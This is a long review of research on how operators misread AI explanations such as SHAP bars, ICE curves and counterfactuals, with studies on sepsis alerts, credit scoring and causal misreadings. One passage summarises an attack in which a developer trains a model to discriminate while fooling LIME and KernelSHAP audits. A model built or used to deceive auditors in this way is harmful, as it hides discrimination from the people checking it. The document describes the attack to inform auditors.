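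Epic recommends hiding a patient's score during the first hour if no blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. At Wong and colleagues' sites, between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases began in that hour without a blood count. For these patients, a missing score meant only that the model had too little data, and staff who read it as a low score would have been falsely reassured. Other systems give an answer even when they lack data. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

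An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, about a third of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis still got an alert, compared with under 1 percent of those younger than 34. But the model caught only about a third of the sepsis cases in the younger group. The chance of sepsis in a young patient was 0.7 percent before anyone looked at the score and 0.5 percent if there was no alert, so a doctor learned almost nothing from the lack of an alert.

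Hospitals can change a model's performance by changing how they use it. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the chance of ranking a patient correctly fell from 62 to 53 percent, barely better than guessing. They suspect that early false alarms suppressed later alerts that would have come closer to the start of sepsis. Their study covered one hospital network and a version of the model without local adjustment, so the loss may be smaller elsewhere. Clinicians need to know when muting is on, because they may otherwise take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

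### One case or the whole model

An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour across many cases. SHAP bars for one applicant are local. A global chart often shows the average size of each feature's bars, regardless of whether they are positive or negative.

Global and local explanations can look very different. In the invented bank, the average borrower missed 0.4 payments. Suppose that nine in ten missed none and the rest missed four. At 2.5 points a payment, missed payments lower the predicted risk by 1 point for the first group and raise it by 9 points for the second. The average size of the effect is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points, so missed payments look unimportant on the global chart. A loan officer who relied on that chart would overlook the main reason for the predictions about borrowers who missed four payments.

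### Compared with what?

Every attribution compares a case with a reference point. For example, the one-feature model *f*(*x*) = 2*x* predicts 10 for a case with *x* = 5. If the reference is *x* = 3, where the prediction is 6, the attribution is +4. If the reference is *x* = 6, where the prediction is 12, the attribution is −2, even though the model and the case are the same.

The loan applicant's one year at her address added 3 points to her predicted risk compared with the average borrower, but it would subtract 1 point compared with someone who had just moved in. An officer who saw only the second figure and didn't know the reference could think the bank's model treated a recent move as a strength. Small bars can mislead in the same way. If the reference is the average child referred to a hotline, a child with typical details may have hardly any bars even when the typical risk is high,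 and a screener could take the nearly empty chart as a sign of safety.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that a feature may look important only because its value is far from the reference value. When features work in combination, changing the reference can also shift credit from one to another. Sarpong and Commey use the model *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ with both features equal to 1. If both are 0 in the reference, each gets half the credit. If *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0 in the reference, *x*₂ gets all of it.

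Operators cannot see these choices in a bar chart. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of Shapley values that differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews with the same screen layout throughout. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but three versions made them clearly more confident. The experiment measured accuracy, speed, confidence and how clear the charts seemed, but not whether participants understood the charts or what they believed about causes.

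### What stays fixed, and whether the explanation is faithful

An ICE curve varies one feature and keeps the others fixed, so part of it may describe people who don't exist. If a bank's model used age and years in the current job, the age curve for a 55-year-old with 30 years in her job would include a prediction for a 20-year-old with 30 years in the job. The bank has no records of anyone like that, so this part of the curve isn't based on data from similar people. An officer who wants to know about a young applicant should enter that applicant's details instead of reading the prediction for that age from an older applicant's curve.

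Faithfulness is much harder for an operator to judge. An officer who saw only the written rationale for the loan applicant could not have known that its remark about unstable circumstances had no basis in the formula. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that fools LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. Both methods test a model on artificial combinations of features. A dishonest developer can train a model to discriminate against real applicants but give harmless outputs for the artificial ones. The charts then show no sign of discrimination, and a compliance officer who relied on them would wrongly clear the model.

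Explanations can also fail without any dishonesty. The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues in which many popular explanation methods were no better than chance at estimating which features mattered.

### Would another method or another run agree?

Different attribution methods often rank features differently for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, the typical correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). *GRANITE* (2026) names two main sources of such disagreement: how a method splits credit between features that work in combination, and how it treats correlated features. Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict reveals something about the model only if both methods use the same reference and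 make the same other choices, because otherwise they measure different things.

The same method can also give different explanations for the same prediction. Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every set of features, so most software estimates them, filling in missing features from a sample of past cases. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the case the same and repeated the calculation five times, with a new sample of 100 past cases each time. For a neural network on one large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed between two runs in 42.9 percent of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96 percent of runs. Even confident predictions sometimes had unstable explanations.

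When several features have nearly equal shares, tiny changes can reorder them. The bars may hardly change in size, but someone who reads only the top three will get a different explanation. A loan officer who tells a rejected applicant that her savings were the main problem might have named the length of the loan after another run. One way of summarising the past cases made the results much more repeatable, but its top three features often differed from those calculated from the full data. Getting the same chart twice therefore doesn't show that the ranking is correct.

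Changing the model can change the explanation even when the recommendation stays the same. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP feature rankings for cases where all five gave the same yes-or-no prediction. In 35.4 percent of comparisons, the correlation between two rankings was below 0.5. For some defendants whom two models both rated as likely to reoffend, prior convictions ranked first in one model and age ranked first in the other. A judge who took either factor as *the* reason a defendant was dangerous would be relying on a developer's choice of model.

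Disagreement was greatest between logistic regression and models built from decision trees. Thackshanaramana attributes this to the type of model, but also used different SHAP procedures for the two types. With LIME on five of the datasets, the extra disagreement fell from 0.26 to 0.08, so some of it probably comes from the explanation method. The practical problem for an operator is the same whether the disagreement comes from the model or the explanation method.

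*XALIGN* (2026) presents a display that marks where three methods agree and where they conflict, and treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is robust. The display is more useful for finding cases that need a closer look than for reassuring operators, because attribution methods can agree and still be wrong.

### How much should a busy operator have to know?

Many professionals want to know more about a model than which factors led to a result. *DR-LabStack* (2026) describes a study by Cai and colleagues of 21 pathologists who used an AI assistant for prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the model's general limitations and its designers' aims, as well as the reasons for individual results. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), users wanted performance figures and the developers' assumptions about how people would work with the system. Designers can't anticipate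 every case that doesn't suit the model, but an operator who knows these things can notice one.

The opposing view is that the system should do most of this work. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) argues that training people in AI is no substitute for building transparency into the system. In the paper's workshops at a European university hospital, 13 of 29 respondents had never come across the idea of AI transparency. When participants later ranked their priorities, 84 percent called the ability to request human review essential, and 68 percent said the same of an explanation of the deciding factors. But the participants had volunteered, and a ranking of priorities can't show which approach leads to better decisions.

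Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, suggest a compromise in which a quick overview comes with optional detail underneath. They showed 15 heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three kinds of explanation for one patient's risk. Most preferred SHAP for its simple graphic, but the study did not test whether they read it correctly. A simple bar chart also usually leaves out its reference point and how stable its ranking is. Detail that an operator needs to read the overview shouldn't be optional.

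It makes sense to divide the work by who can find out each fact. An operator can't test faithfulness or rerun an explanation between patients, so the supplier should do that and show features as tied when their order isn't stable. The reference point and the features held fixed can go in a label on the chart. The share of alarms that are right depends on the local base rate, so the hospital or bank has to measure it, as Wong and colleagues recommend for the sepsis model. The operator then needs to learn only what outcome the model predicts and over what period, how often alarms are right at their site, whether the percentages are calibrated, and which cases the model handles badly or can't detect.

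This division depends on suppliers disclosing what they know. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, which are standard information sheets about AI models. Nearly all stated the intended uses, fewer gave limitations, and none covered explainability. US rules have required developers of certified health software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how they built and tested it. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping this requirement, and ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* presents the change as a way to reduce burden and costs.

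According to the law firm Reed Smith, regulators also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In its letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label, and The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticised the plan as weakening oversight. The regulators may be right that few bedside clinicians benefit from 31 facts, but the hospital staff who choose, test and label the system need those facts and would otherwise have little to pass on to the clinicians.

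## Why do people read more into an explanation than it contains, and what corrects this?

People can understand everything in an explanation and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 adults in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw predictions of whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease, along with four kinds of explanation. These were a chart ranking the features by overall importance, a map of how the prediction changed as two features varied, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself, shown as a formula or a decision tree. The researchers used simple models so they could be sure every explanation was faithful.

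For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about information in the explanation, and the other was about something relevant that it left out. With the importance chart, for example, they judged whether raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart ranked the features without showing whether each one raised or lowered the predicted risk.

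Participants judged the contents correctly 85 percent of the time for the map, 68 percent for the importance chart, 53 percent for the counterfactual explanation and 50 percent for the model itself. They were much worse at recognising what was missing. Their best result was 39 percent, for counterfactual explanations, while random guessing among the three answers would give 33 percent. On average they chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

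An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can answer. An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion that needs information the explanation doesn't contain. A causal misreading is one example, but many others concern only the model, such as mistaking a feature's overall importance for its effect on one person's prediction.

Confidence was a poor guide to who had made this mistake. Participants who judged the contents correctly were more confident than those who got them wrong. But when information was missing, those who wrongly gave an answer were more confident than those who saw that there was none, at least for the importance chart and the model itself. A supervisor who asked operators how well they understood an importance chart might therefore put the most trust in those who had read too much into it.

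Psychologists call a similar mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's belief that they understand something in far greater depth than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. Chromik and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2021 and found that people who saw attributions for single predictions overestimated what they had learned and drew conclusions about the model as a whole.

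Understanding a chart doesn't seem to protect people from overreading it. In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants who scored well on an explanation's contents did about as badly on the missing information as everyone else. Xuan and colleagues go further and conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading, but their evidence for this is rather thin. Participants recognised missing information significantly more often with counterfactual explanations, but the importance chart and the map were not significantly worse than the model itself. Each explanation was also tested with its own statements, which may not have been equally hard.

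### Data scientists make similar mistakes

Technical training helps less than one might expect. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some got SHAP charts, and the others got charts from a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. All had a printed tutorial on their charts.

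The researchers built six common problems into the task. In one, they changed the recorded age to 38, the average, for a tenth of the high earners, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd. Another said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

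Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe what the score axis meant on a chart for a single prediction, and more than half had no correct idea of it. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the recorded outcomes.

About half of the people in the survey saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they rated it about as ready for use. People also made up reasons for what they saw. One participant with real SHAP charts approved of the higher predictions for widowed people "since they are more likely to inherit assets", although the charts contained no information about inheritance.

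Kaur and colleagues measured chart reading, confidence and willingness to use the model, but not causal belief. Their results give some reason for optimism about training, because people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model.

Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary. In *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's *Cursor*, Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts discuss their study of data scientists. They explain that people use "feature importance" to mean either how much the prediction changes after a very small change to the feature or how much it depends on the feature having its current value instead of other possible values. Some of the data scientists they interviewed expected a mixture of these two measurements, which doesn't exist.

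The invented bank's model shows how much these measurements can differ. Take a borrower who has lived at her address for seven years. The model counts only the first five years, so one more year would make no difference to her predicted risk. Compared with the average borrower's stay, though, hers lowers the predicted risk by 1 point, and SHAP would show a bar of that size. Another borrower spends 24 percent of his income on debt, which is exactly the average. SHAP would show no bar for his debt, yet each additional percentage point would raise his predicted risk by a quarter of a point. A loan officer who saw no bar and concluded that more debt wouldn't matter would be wrong about the model itself.

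Changing the chart style may not help much. In two experiments with 546 people, Collaris, Liang and Willemsen compared three ways of drawing attributions. Ordinary bar charts worked as well as waterfall plots, which show the shares adding up step by step, even though the questions were about the properties that waterfall plots emphasise. Force plots, which push all the shares together along one line, seemed to work worse. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants asked of a force plot, "Am I supposed to have some sort of calipers?" The experiments tested how well the charts communicate importance, so they can't show whether any of them reduces out-of-scope inferences.

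### How people fill the gaps

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people for *Explanation Navigator* to find out how people reason when an explanation lacks the answer. Each interview lasted 70 to 90 minutes. All nine participants had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning. The interviews were about Alex, who had applied for a higher credit limit. A neural network with six features had scored him 31, and he needed 50.

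Participants saw a SHAP attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. They studied each for two minutes and then answered four questions using only that explanation:

- Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score?
- Did his current value for a particular feature help or hurt his score?
- If that value increased and everything else stayed the same, would the predicted score go up or down?
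- What could he change to get a predicted score of 50?

None of the explanations could answer all four. Participants generally read the contents correctly, but they rarely noticed when the answer was missing. Instead, they reasoned from an assumption about how the explanation worked.

| Explanation | Question outside its scope | What participants assumed | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Would a higher value raise the score? | The sign and size of a feature's share show what a change would do | 4 of 9 |
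| Attribution | What could Alex change? | The signs show which way to move each feature | 3 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most? | The features that have to change are the most important | 7 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | Did the current value help or hurt? | A value that has to rise must have hurt the score | 4 of 9 |
| ICE curve | Which features mattered most? | The size or shape of the curve shows importance | 9 of 9 |
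| ICE curve | Did the current value help or hurt? | The curve's position at the current value shows this | 6 of 9 |
| ICE curve | Is the pattern the same for other applicants? | The trends carry over from Alex | 9 of 9 |

These assumptions are hard to notice because they are reasonable guesses. One participant saw three negative bars in the attribution and concluded that the three values were too low and should go up. But suppose a model gives the most points to people with four loans and takes off two points for every loan above or below that. Someone with one loan and someone with seven both lose six points, so their bars for this feature are identical. One more loan would raise the first person's score by two points and lower the second person's by two.

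The applicant to the invented bank, who moved house a year ago, provides two more counterexamples. One of her counterfactual explanations changes only her years at the address, although that feature had the smallest share of the credit for her prediction. Her steepest ICE curve is the one for missed payments, which rises by 2.5 points per missed payment, yet debt had the largest share of the credit. Steepness depends partly on the units. If the bank measured debt in tenths of income instead of percentage points, the debt curve would also rise by 2.5 points per unit.

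All nine participants also added up the effects of several ICE curves to work out how Alex could reach a score of 50. Xuan and colleagues count this as a question the curves can answer, which is correct for a single change. Adding up several changes works only if each feature's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others, and that can't be assumed with a neural network.

The researchers call such explanations "leaky", after the software term "leaky abstraction". An abstraction hides details so that people can use something without knowing how it works. It leaks when they need those details to avoid a mistake. A loan officer who only wants to know which feature moved the prediction most can use an attribution without knowing how it was computed. The attribution becomes leaky when he asks what a change would do, because he then needs to know that the method compared the current values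 with an average and didn't test that change. Someone can therefore read a chart correctly for one question and misread it for the next.

The interviews may exaggerate the problem, since an interviewer who asks a question seems to expect an answer. But participants in the later experiment could choose "cannot tell from this explanation", and without help they still rarely chose it when it was the right answer.

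### Why more explanations did not help

In 2023, Xuan and colleagues suggested showing explanations that fill each other's gaps. For example, putting an importance chart next to a counterfactual explanation should stop people from guessing at importance. They later tried this in the interviews. After seeing the explanations separately, participants saw all three on one dashboard, which contained the answers to all four questions.

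Most participants didn't use the dashboard that way. They tended to pick a favourite explanation and answer most questions from it. They took another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to agree, and ignored it if it didn't fit. One participant ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw a similar ranking in the attribution, and concluded that ICE curves were a valid way to rank features, but the two rankings only happened to agree for Alex. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and kept using the ICE curves for questions the curves couldn't answer.

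Participants then tried a chatbot. A language model interpreted each question and chose a suitable explanation, while ordinary software calculated the values so that the language model couldn't make them up. The chatbot made information easier to find, but the misreadings often persisted. One person read an attribution and still believed that the features in a counterfactual explanation must be the important ones. Another was confused that the ranking for all applicants differed from the ranking for Alex. The chatbot gave them correct information but didn't explain why their original explanation couldn't provide it.

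The interviews show that people can keep a misconception even after seeing the correct answer on the screen, which is a problem for any training that only shows operators more charts. With nine people and no comparison group, the interviews can't show how often a dashboard or chatbot fails.

### Refuting a misconception and replacing it

Teachers have long had the same difficulty. Students can read the correct account and still keep their misconceptions. According to a theory by the psychologists Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien, new knowledge doesn't erase old knowledge. People revise a belief more readily when they have the old idea and a plausible alternative in mind together, because they notice the conflict only then.

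Refutation texts state a misconception, explain why it is wrong and give the correct account. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in support of such texts. They also cite an experiment by Rich and colleagues in which people revised misconceptions more successfully when the refutation came with an explanation than when they were only told that they were wrong.

Take a loan officer who believes that a feature with a negative bar needs a higher value. There are three ways to respond:

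- A description of the chart: the bars show how each feature moved this prediction away from the average. He can accept this and keep his belief.
- A refutation: a negative bar doesn't show that a higher value would help, because the chart compares the current value with an average and doesn't test higher values. He now knows that his reasoning was wrong but still has no answer.
- A refutation with a replacement: he gets the same correction along with an ICE curve, which does test higher values and shows what the model would predict.

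The Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that follows the last approach. Its developers wrote an entry for each type of explanation, covering its purpose, how the software produces it and what people can't infer from it. When a user asks a question, a language model checks it against the entry for the explanation on the screen. If that explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. The original stays visible, so the user can compare the two.

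The chatbot mentions only the limit relevant to the question. Xuan and colleagues argue that a full list of limits would leave users to work out which ones apply to them. The objection is sensible, but they did not compare the chatbot with a full list.

### The experiment with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people, about 71 percent of whom reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Each person worked with either attributions or ICE curves, in one of three conditions. Some saw only the explanation with a short note about what it showed. Others also had a limited chatbot, which explained why a question was out of scope but offered no other explanation, and the rest had the full chatbot.

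Everyone first studied two sample applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Then, without the chatbots, everyone answered five questions about each of two new applicants. The questions were much like those in the interviews, plus one about whether a pattern held for all applicants. Participants could answer four of the ten questions from the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

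| Condition | Attribution: unanswerable questions recognised | Attribution: answerable questions correct | ICE curve: unanswerable questions recognised | ICE curve: answerable questions correct (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation alone | 28.7% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 76% |
| With chatbot that disclosed limits | 49.7% | 79.2% | 34.3% | 72% |
| With chatbot that also gave another explanation | 65.7% | 80.4% | 60.6% | 89% |

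The last column is calculated from the overall scores for ICE curves, given that four of the ten questions were answerable. It may be inaccurate, because the same arithmetic doesn't reproduce the overall attribution scores in two of the three groups. The differences in recognising unanswerable questions are large and statistically significant, both between each chatbot and the explanation alone and between the two chatbots.

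The gains are impressive given that people spent only six or seven minutes with the chatbot and didn't have it during the test. Still, people who had used the full chatbot answered more than a third of the questions they should have declined. The short note in the first condition did little, since people who had it failed to recognise most of the unanswerable questions. A label that describes what a chart shows is still useful, but an operator may also need to be told specifically what the chart doesn't show.

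People's own ratings would have been a poor way to judge the training. Neither chatbot significantly changed how easy people found the explanations to understand. Among people shown attributions, those who had learned only about the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than those who had no chatbot did, probably because they noticed for the first time how much was missing. An organisation that judged training by satisfaction could easily drop the part that made people more careful.

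### Did people just become readier to answer "cannot tell"?

"Cannot tell" was the right answer to six of the ten questions, so someone who chose it every time would have recognised every unanswerable question without understanding anything. People with a chatbot had also just spent several minutes hearing about limits, so some of their gain could come from a general reluctance to commit to an answer.

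If that were the whole explanation, their scores should have fallen on the answerable questions, where "cannot tell" was wrong. Instead, those scores rose from 67.6 percent to about 80 percent with attributions.

The scores also show that the full chatbot made people better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Every mistaken "cannot tell" is an error on an answerable question, so the error rate on those questions sets an upper limit on how often people made that mistake. With attributions and the full chatbot, people answered "cannot tell" to 65.7 percent of the unanswerable questions and at most 19.6 percent of the answerable ones, a gap of at least 46 percentage points. Without a chatbot, the gap would be 28.7 points if nobody gave a mistaken "cannot tell", and smaller otherwise. For ICE curves, the calculated scores support the same conclusion, with a gap of at least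 about 50 points with the full chatbot and at most 16 without one.

The result for the limited chatbot is less certain. With attributions, the gap was at least 28.9 points, almost exactly the highest possible gap without a chatbot. With ICE curves, the calculated score on answerable questions fell slightly, from 76 to 72 percent. A few people may have become too cautious, but a difference this small could be due to chance. An operator who learns only what a chart can't show might start to distrust what it does show, which is a reason to teach both together.

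Someone could also get better at sorting questions without understanding the method, by memorizing that an attribution is for ranking features and that any question about a change gets "cannot tell". That rule would work in this test and be useful at work, but it would probably fail with an unfamiliar chart or a new kind of question.

### What the experiment leaves open

The comparison isn't entirely fair to people who saw the explanation alone. Only people with a chatbot were told that their goal was to identify what the explanation could and couldn't provide. They also saw suggested questions, and one of these, about whether improving an applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score, was close to a question in the test. They spent about 16 minutes on the study, while the others spent 10. Some of the gain may therefore come from instructions and practice that a trainer could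 provide without a chatbot.

The comparison between the two chatbots is better, because both groups had the same instructions and spent nearly the same amount of time. Adding a second explanation raised recognition by 16 points for attributions and 26 points for ICE curves. This supports the theory that people give up a misconception more easily when they get a replacement along with the refutation. But no group in the experiment got the second explanation without the refutation. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because that approach had already failed in the interviews, but nine interviews are too few to rule it out. The second explanation might have produced some of the extra gain by itself, just by showing people what a different chart looks like.

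People asked the chatbots about 11 or 12 questions on average, barely more than the required ten. About 78 percent of those questions were out of scope, so people do want information that their explanation lacks, although the suggested questions may have raised the figure. Operators with a queue of cases may not ask at all unless required to. The chatbot also made mistakes, choosing the right tool for 83 of the 100 questions that the researchers checked by hand. A trainer with a few prepared examples could avoid most such errors, but couldn't answer every question an operator might have.

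The test came straight after the practice and used the same credit scenario and type of explanation. Nobody knows whether the effect would last for a week, or whether someone who had learned the limits of attributions would be more careful with ICE curves. The participants were members of the public who imagined a credit application. A nurse or a fraud analyst knows more about the subject and could use that knowledge to spot a strange conclusion, or to invent a convincing reason for one, as some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study did.

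The most important limit for causal misreading is that every question was about the model. The experiment measured understanding of explanations, but not beliefs about causes in the world or the accuracy of decisions. Credit also makes the difference between the model and the world easy to overlook, because the score decides whether Alex gets his higher limit. If he changes something and the score rises above 50, he gets what he wants. A nurse, however, wants to prevent sepsis, and a lower sepsis score does not help her patient if the infection is still there.

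This affects the replacement more than the refutation. A trainer can explain to a nurse why an attribution doesn't show which treatment would help. But every explanation the chatbot can offer instead describes the model or its data, and the nurse could mistake an ICE curve that falls as a feature changes for a treatment plan. The Colorado screeners had the same worry about their what-if screen. For a question about treatment, the replacement has to come from outside the system, from a clinical trial or a treatment guideline. If there is no such evidence, the operator needs to know that.

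## Do explanations create false causal beliefs, and does a warning correct them?

To test whether people misread explanations as causal, researchers have to ask them what they believe about the world as well as the model. Tešić and Hahn, who gave the earlier example of Tom and the penthouse apartment, did this in two experiments with 364 members of the public. The first tested whether counterfactual explanations make people treat a model's features as causes, and the second whether a short note prevents this.

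### Advice for Tom

In the first experiment, 93 people imagined that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked for advice. They considered nine factors, including hours of sleep. An advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sector plausibly affect pay. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts, regular skiing trips and a penthouse apartment are more likely to result from a high salary. An office plant and a smart watch have no obvious connection with pay.

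One group heard nothing about AI. A second group read that an AI system used these factors to predict whether someone earned at least £30,000 a year, close to the UK median, and that it predicted that Tom earned less. A third group read the same prediction plus a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for instance that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

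Everyone then answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Would you expect employees who have it to earn more?
- Would you recommend that Tom get it in the hope of increasing his salary?

The first question is about observing, *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*), and the second is about intervening, *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)). Someone who distinguishes them can rate the penthouse high on the first and low on the second, as participants generally did.

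Asking both questions also answers an objection. People who learn that a system uses office plants to predict salaries have some reason to think the two are correlated. Since correlation is weak evidence of causation, they might become slightly more willing to recommend a plant. If that were all that happened, the explanations should have raised the ratings on the first question too.

People who saw explanations were more willing to recommend acting on the factors than people who saw only the prediction (p < .001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike). The two groups' ratings of how well the factors predict salary did not differ significantly (p = .36). Compared with hearing nothing about AI, seeing the prediction alone changed people's ratings but not their recommendations.

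Recommendations for the degree and the sector did not differ significantly between the groups. People already recommended both, and the scale stopped at 100. The increase therefore came from the other factors, most of which Tom has little reason to act on.

Tešić and Hahn call the effect relatively small, at about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. They plot the ratings but don't report numerical averages, so it is hard to tell how many points the ratings rose. The 3 percent figure is also consistent with a test that treated all 837 ratings as independent observations, although each person gave nine. The p-values are therefore only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence.

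### Why "if" suggests a cause

People often work out causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise. Tešić and Hahn cite an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne about a runner who takes a painkiller for a sprained ankle, feels tired as a side effect and loses the race. People judge that the painkiller caused the loss if they know of another painkiller without that side effect, but they blame it less if the alternative would also have made the runner tired.

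A counterfactual explanation of a prediction has the same form as a causal claim, but it describes only what the system would have predicted. If a reader drops the words about the system, "If Tom had rented a penthouse, the system would have predicted a higher salary" becomes the claim that renting a penthouse would have raised Tom's salary. A busy operator could easily drop those words without noticing.

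Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, also compared counterfactual explanations with ones that use "because". They asked 127 people to learn how an app judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. One group read counterfactual explanations, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group read that John was over the limit because he had drunk four units, and a third saw only the verdict. Everyone practised on 40 cases and then predicted the app's verdict on 40 new ones without explanations.

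Across both phases, people were right 63.6 percent of the time with counterfactual explanations, 61.4 percent with causal ones and 59.0 percent with the verdict alone. Only the difference between counterfactual explanations and the verdict alone was significant. Yet people given counterfactual explanations were clearly more satisfied and trusted the app more than people given causal ones. A designer who chose between the two by asking users would pick counterfactual explanations, without good evidence that they taught users more about the app.

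The study measured how well people could predict the app's output, along with their trust and satisfaction, but not their causal beliefs. It also couldn't have detected a causal misreading, because alcohol does cause a high blood alcohol level, so anyone who took the explanations as statements about the world would have been largely right. People see many true statements of this form in daily life, which may be one reason they trust such statements from a model that has learned only correlations.

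Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, added an unfamiliar subject, the safe handling of chemicals. People again found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. They predicted the system's decisions no better with counterfactual explanations, but made more accurate decisions of their own. When the system was wrong, people found the explanations less helpful for drinking and driving than for chemicals, and agreed with the system less often, because they knew enough about alcohol to notice that something was wrong.

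Nearly everyone knows enough about pay to doubt that an office plant affects it, yet the explanations in the salary experiments still changed people's recommendations. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large for topics people know less about. That seems plausible, but they tested only salaries.

### One added sentence

Some explanations suggest a cause by describing how it might work. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* (Myint et al., 2018) tested this with a quiz question that more than 20,000 students answered in an online data analysis course in January 2013. The students had recently learned the definitions of six types of analysis, including causal analysis and inferential analysis, which describes an association in a larger population.

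The question described a study that took a random sample of people, recorded who smoked and who had lung cancer, and found a strong relationship. This is an inferential analysis because the researchers only observed who smoked. Half the students, chosen at random, saw an extra sentence explaining the relationship by saying that cigarette smoke contains carcinogens such as arsenic and benzene, which make lung cells cancerous. The sentence added no data and did not change how the study was done.

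Among the 5,088 students who saw one version of the answer choices, 31.8 percent of those who read the extra sentence called the analysis causal, compared with 16.6 percent of the others. The gap was similar for two other versions. When the researchers repeated the test later that year with a smaller class, the figures were 34.2 and 14.3 percent.

The experiment is large and the result held up, but smoking is an awkward example because it does cause lung cancer. Some students probably answered from what they already knew instead of what the study could show. Myint et al. think the effect would probably have been smaller with a different example. They also measured how students classified an analysis, which is not quite the same as what the students believed about cancer or would advise a smoker to do.

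Attributions and counterfactual explanations don't usually include a mechanism, but written rationales often do. The remark about "unstable circumstances" in the rationale about the loan applicant suggests a mechanism, as the sentence about carcinogens does. It gives the officer a reason to believe that moving house leads to default, although the bank has no evidence that it does.

### Adding a note about correlation

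Tešić and Hahn ran their second experiment with 271 new participants and the same nine factors. They again had one group that heard nothing about AI, one that saw a prediction, and one that saw a prediction with explanations. They gave half of each group an "Important note".

The note for people who saw explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor can be correlated with a higher salary without causing it. It added that the explanations were about these correlations and "not about which factors are actually causing higher salary". The prediction group's note left out the part about explanations. The group that heard nothing about AI got a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation. The note appeared on its own page at the start, and participants were reminded of it before they answered the questions.

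The table gives the main comparisons from the paper's full set of tests.

| Groups compared | Belief that the factors predict salary | Willingness to recommend acting on them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction against no AI, neither with a note | Different (p = .001) | Higher (p < .001) |
| Explanation against prediction, neither with a note | No significant difference (p = .31) | Higher (p = .02) |
| Explanation with a note against explanation without one | No significant difference (p = .59) | Lower (p = .01) |
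| Explanation with a note against prediction without one | No significant difference (p = .65) | No significant difference (p = .63) |
| Explanation with a note against no AI and no note | Different (p = .001) | Higher (p < .001) |

Without a note, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend acting on the factors. With a note, people were about as willing to do so as those who had seen only a prediction. The note hardly changed ratings of how well the factors predict salary. This is encouraging because a good warning should stop people from treating a correlation as a cause without making them doubt the correlation.

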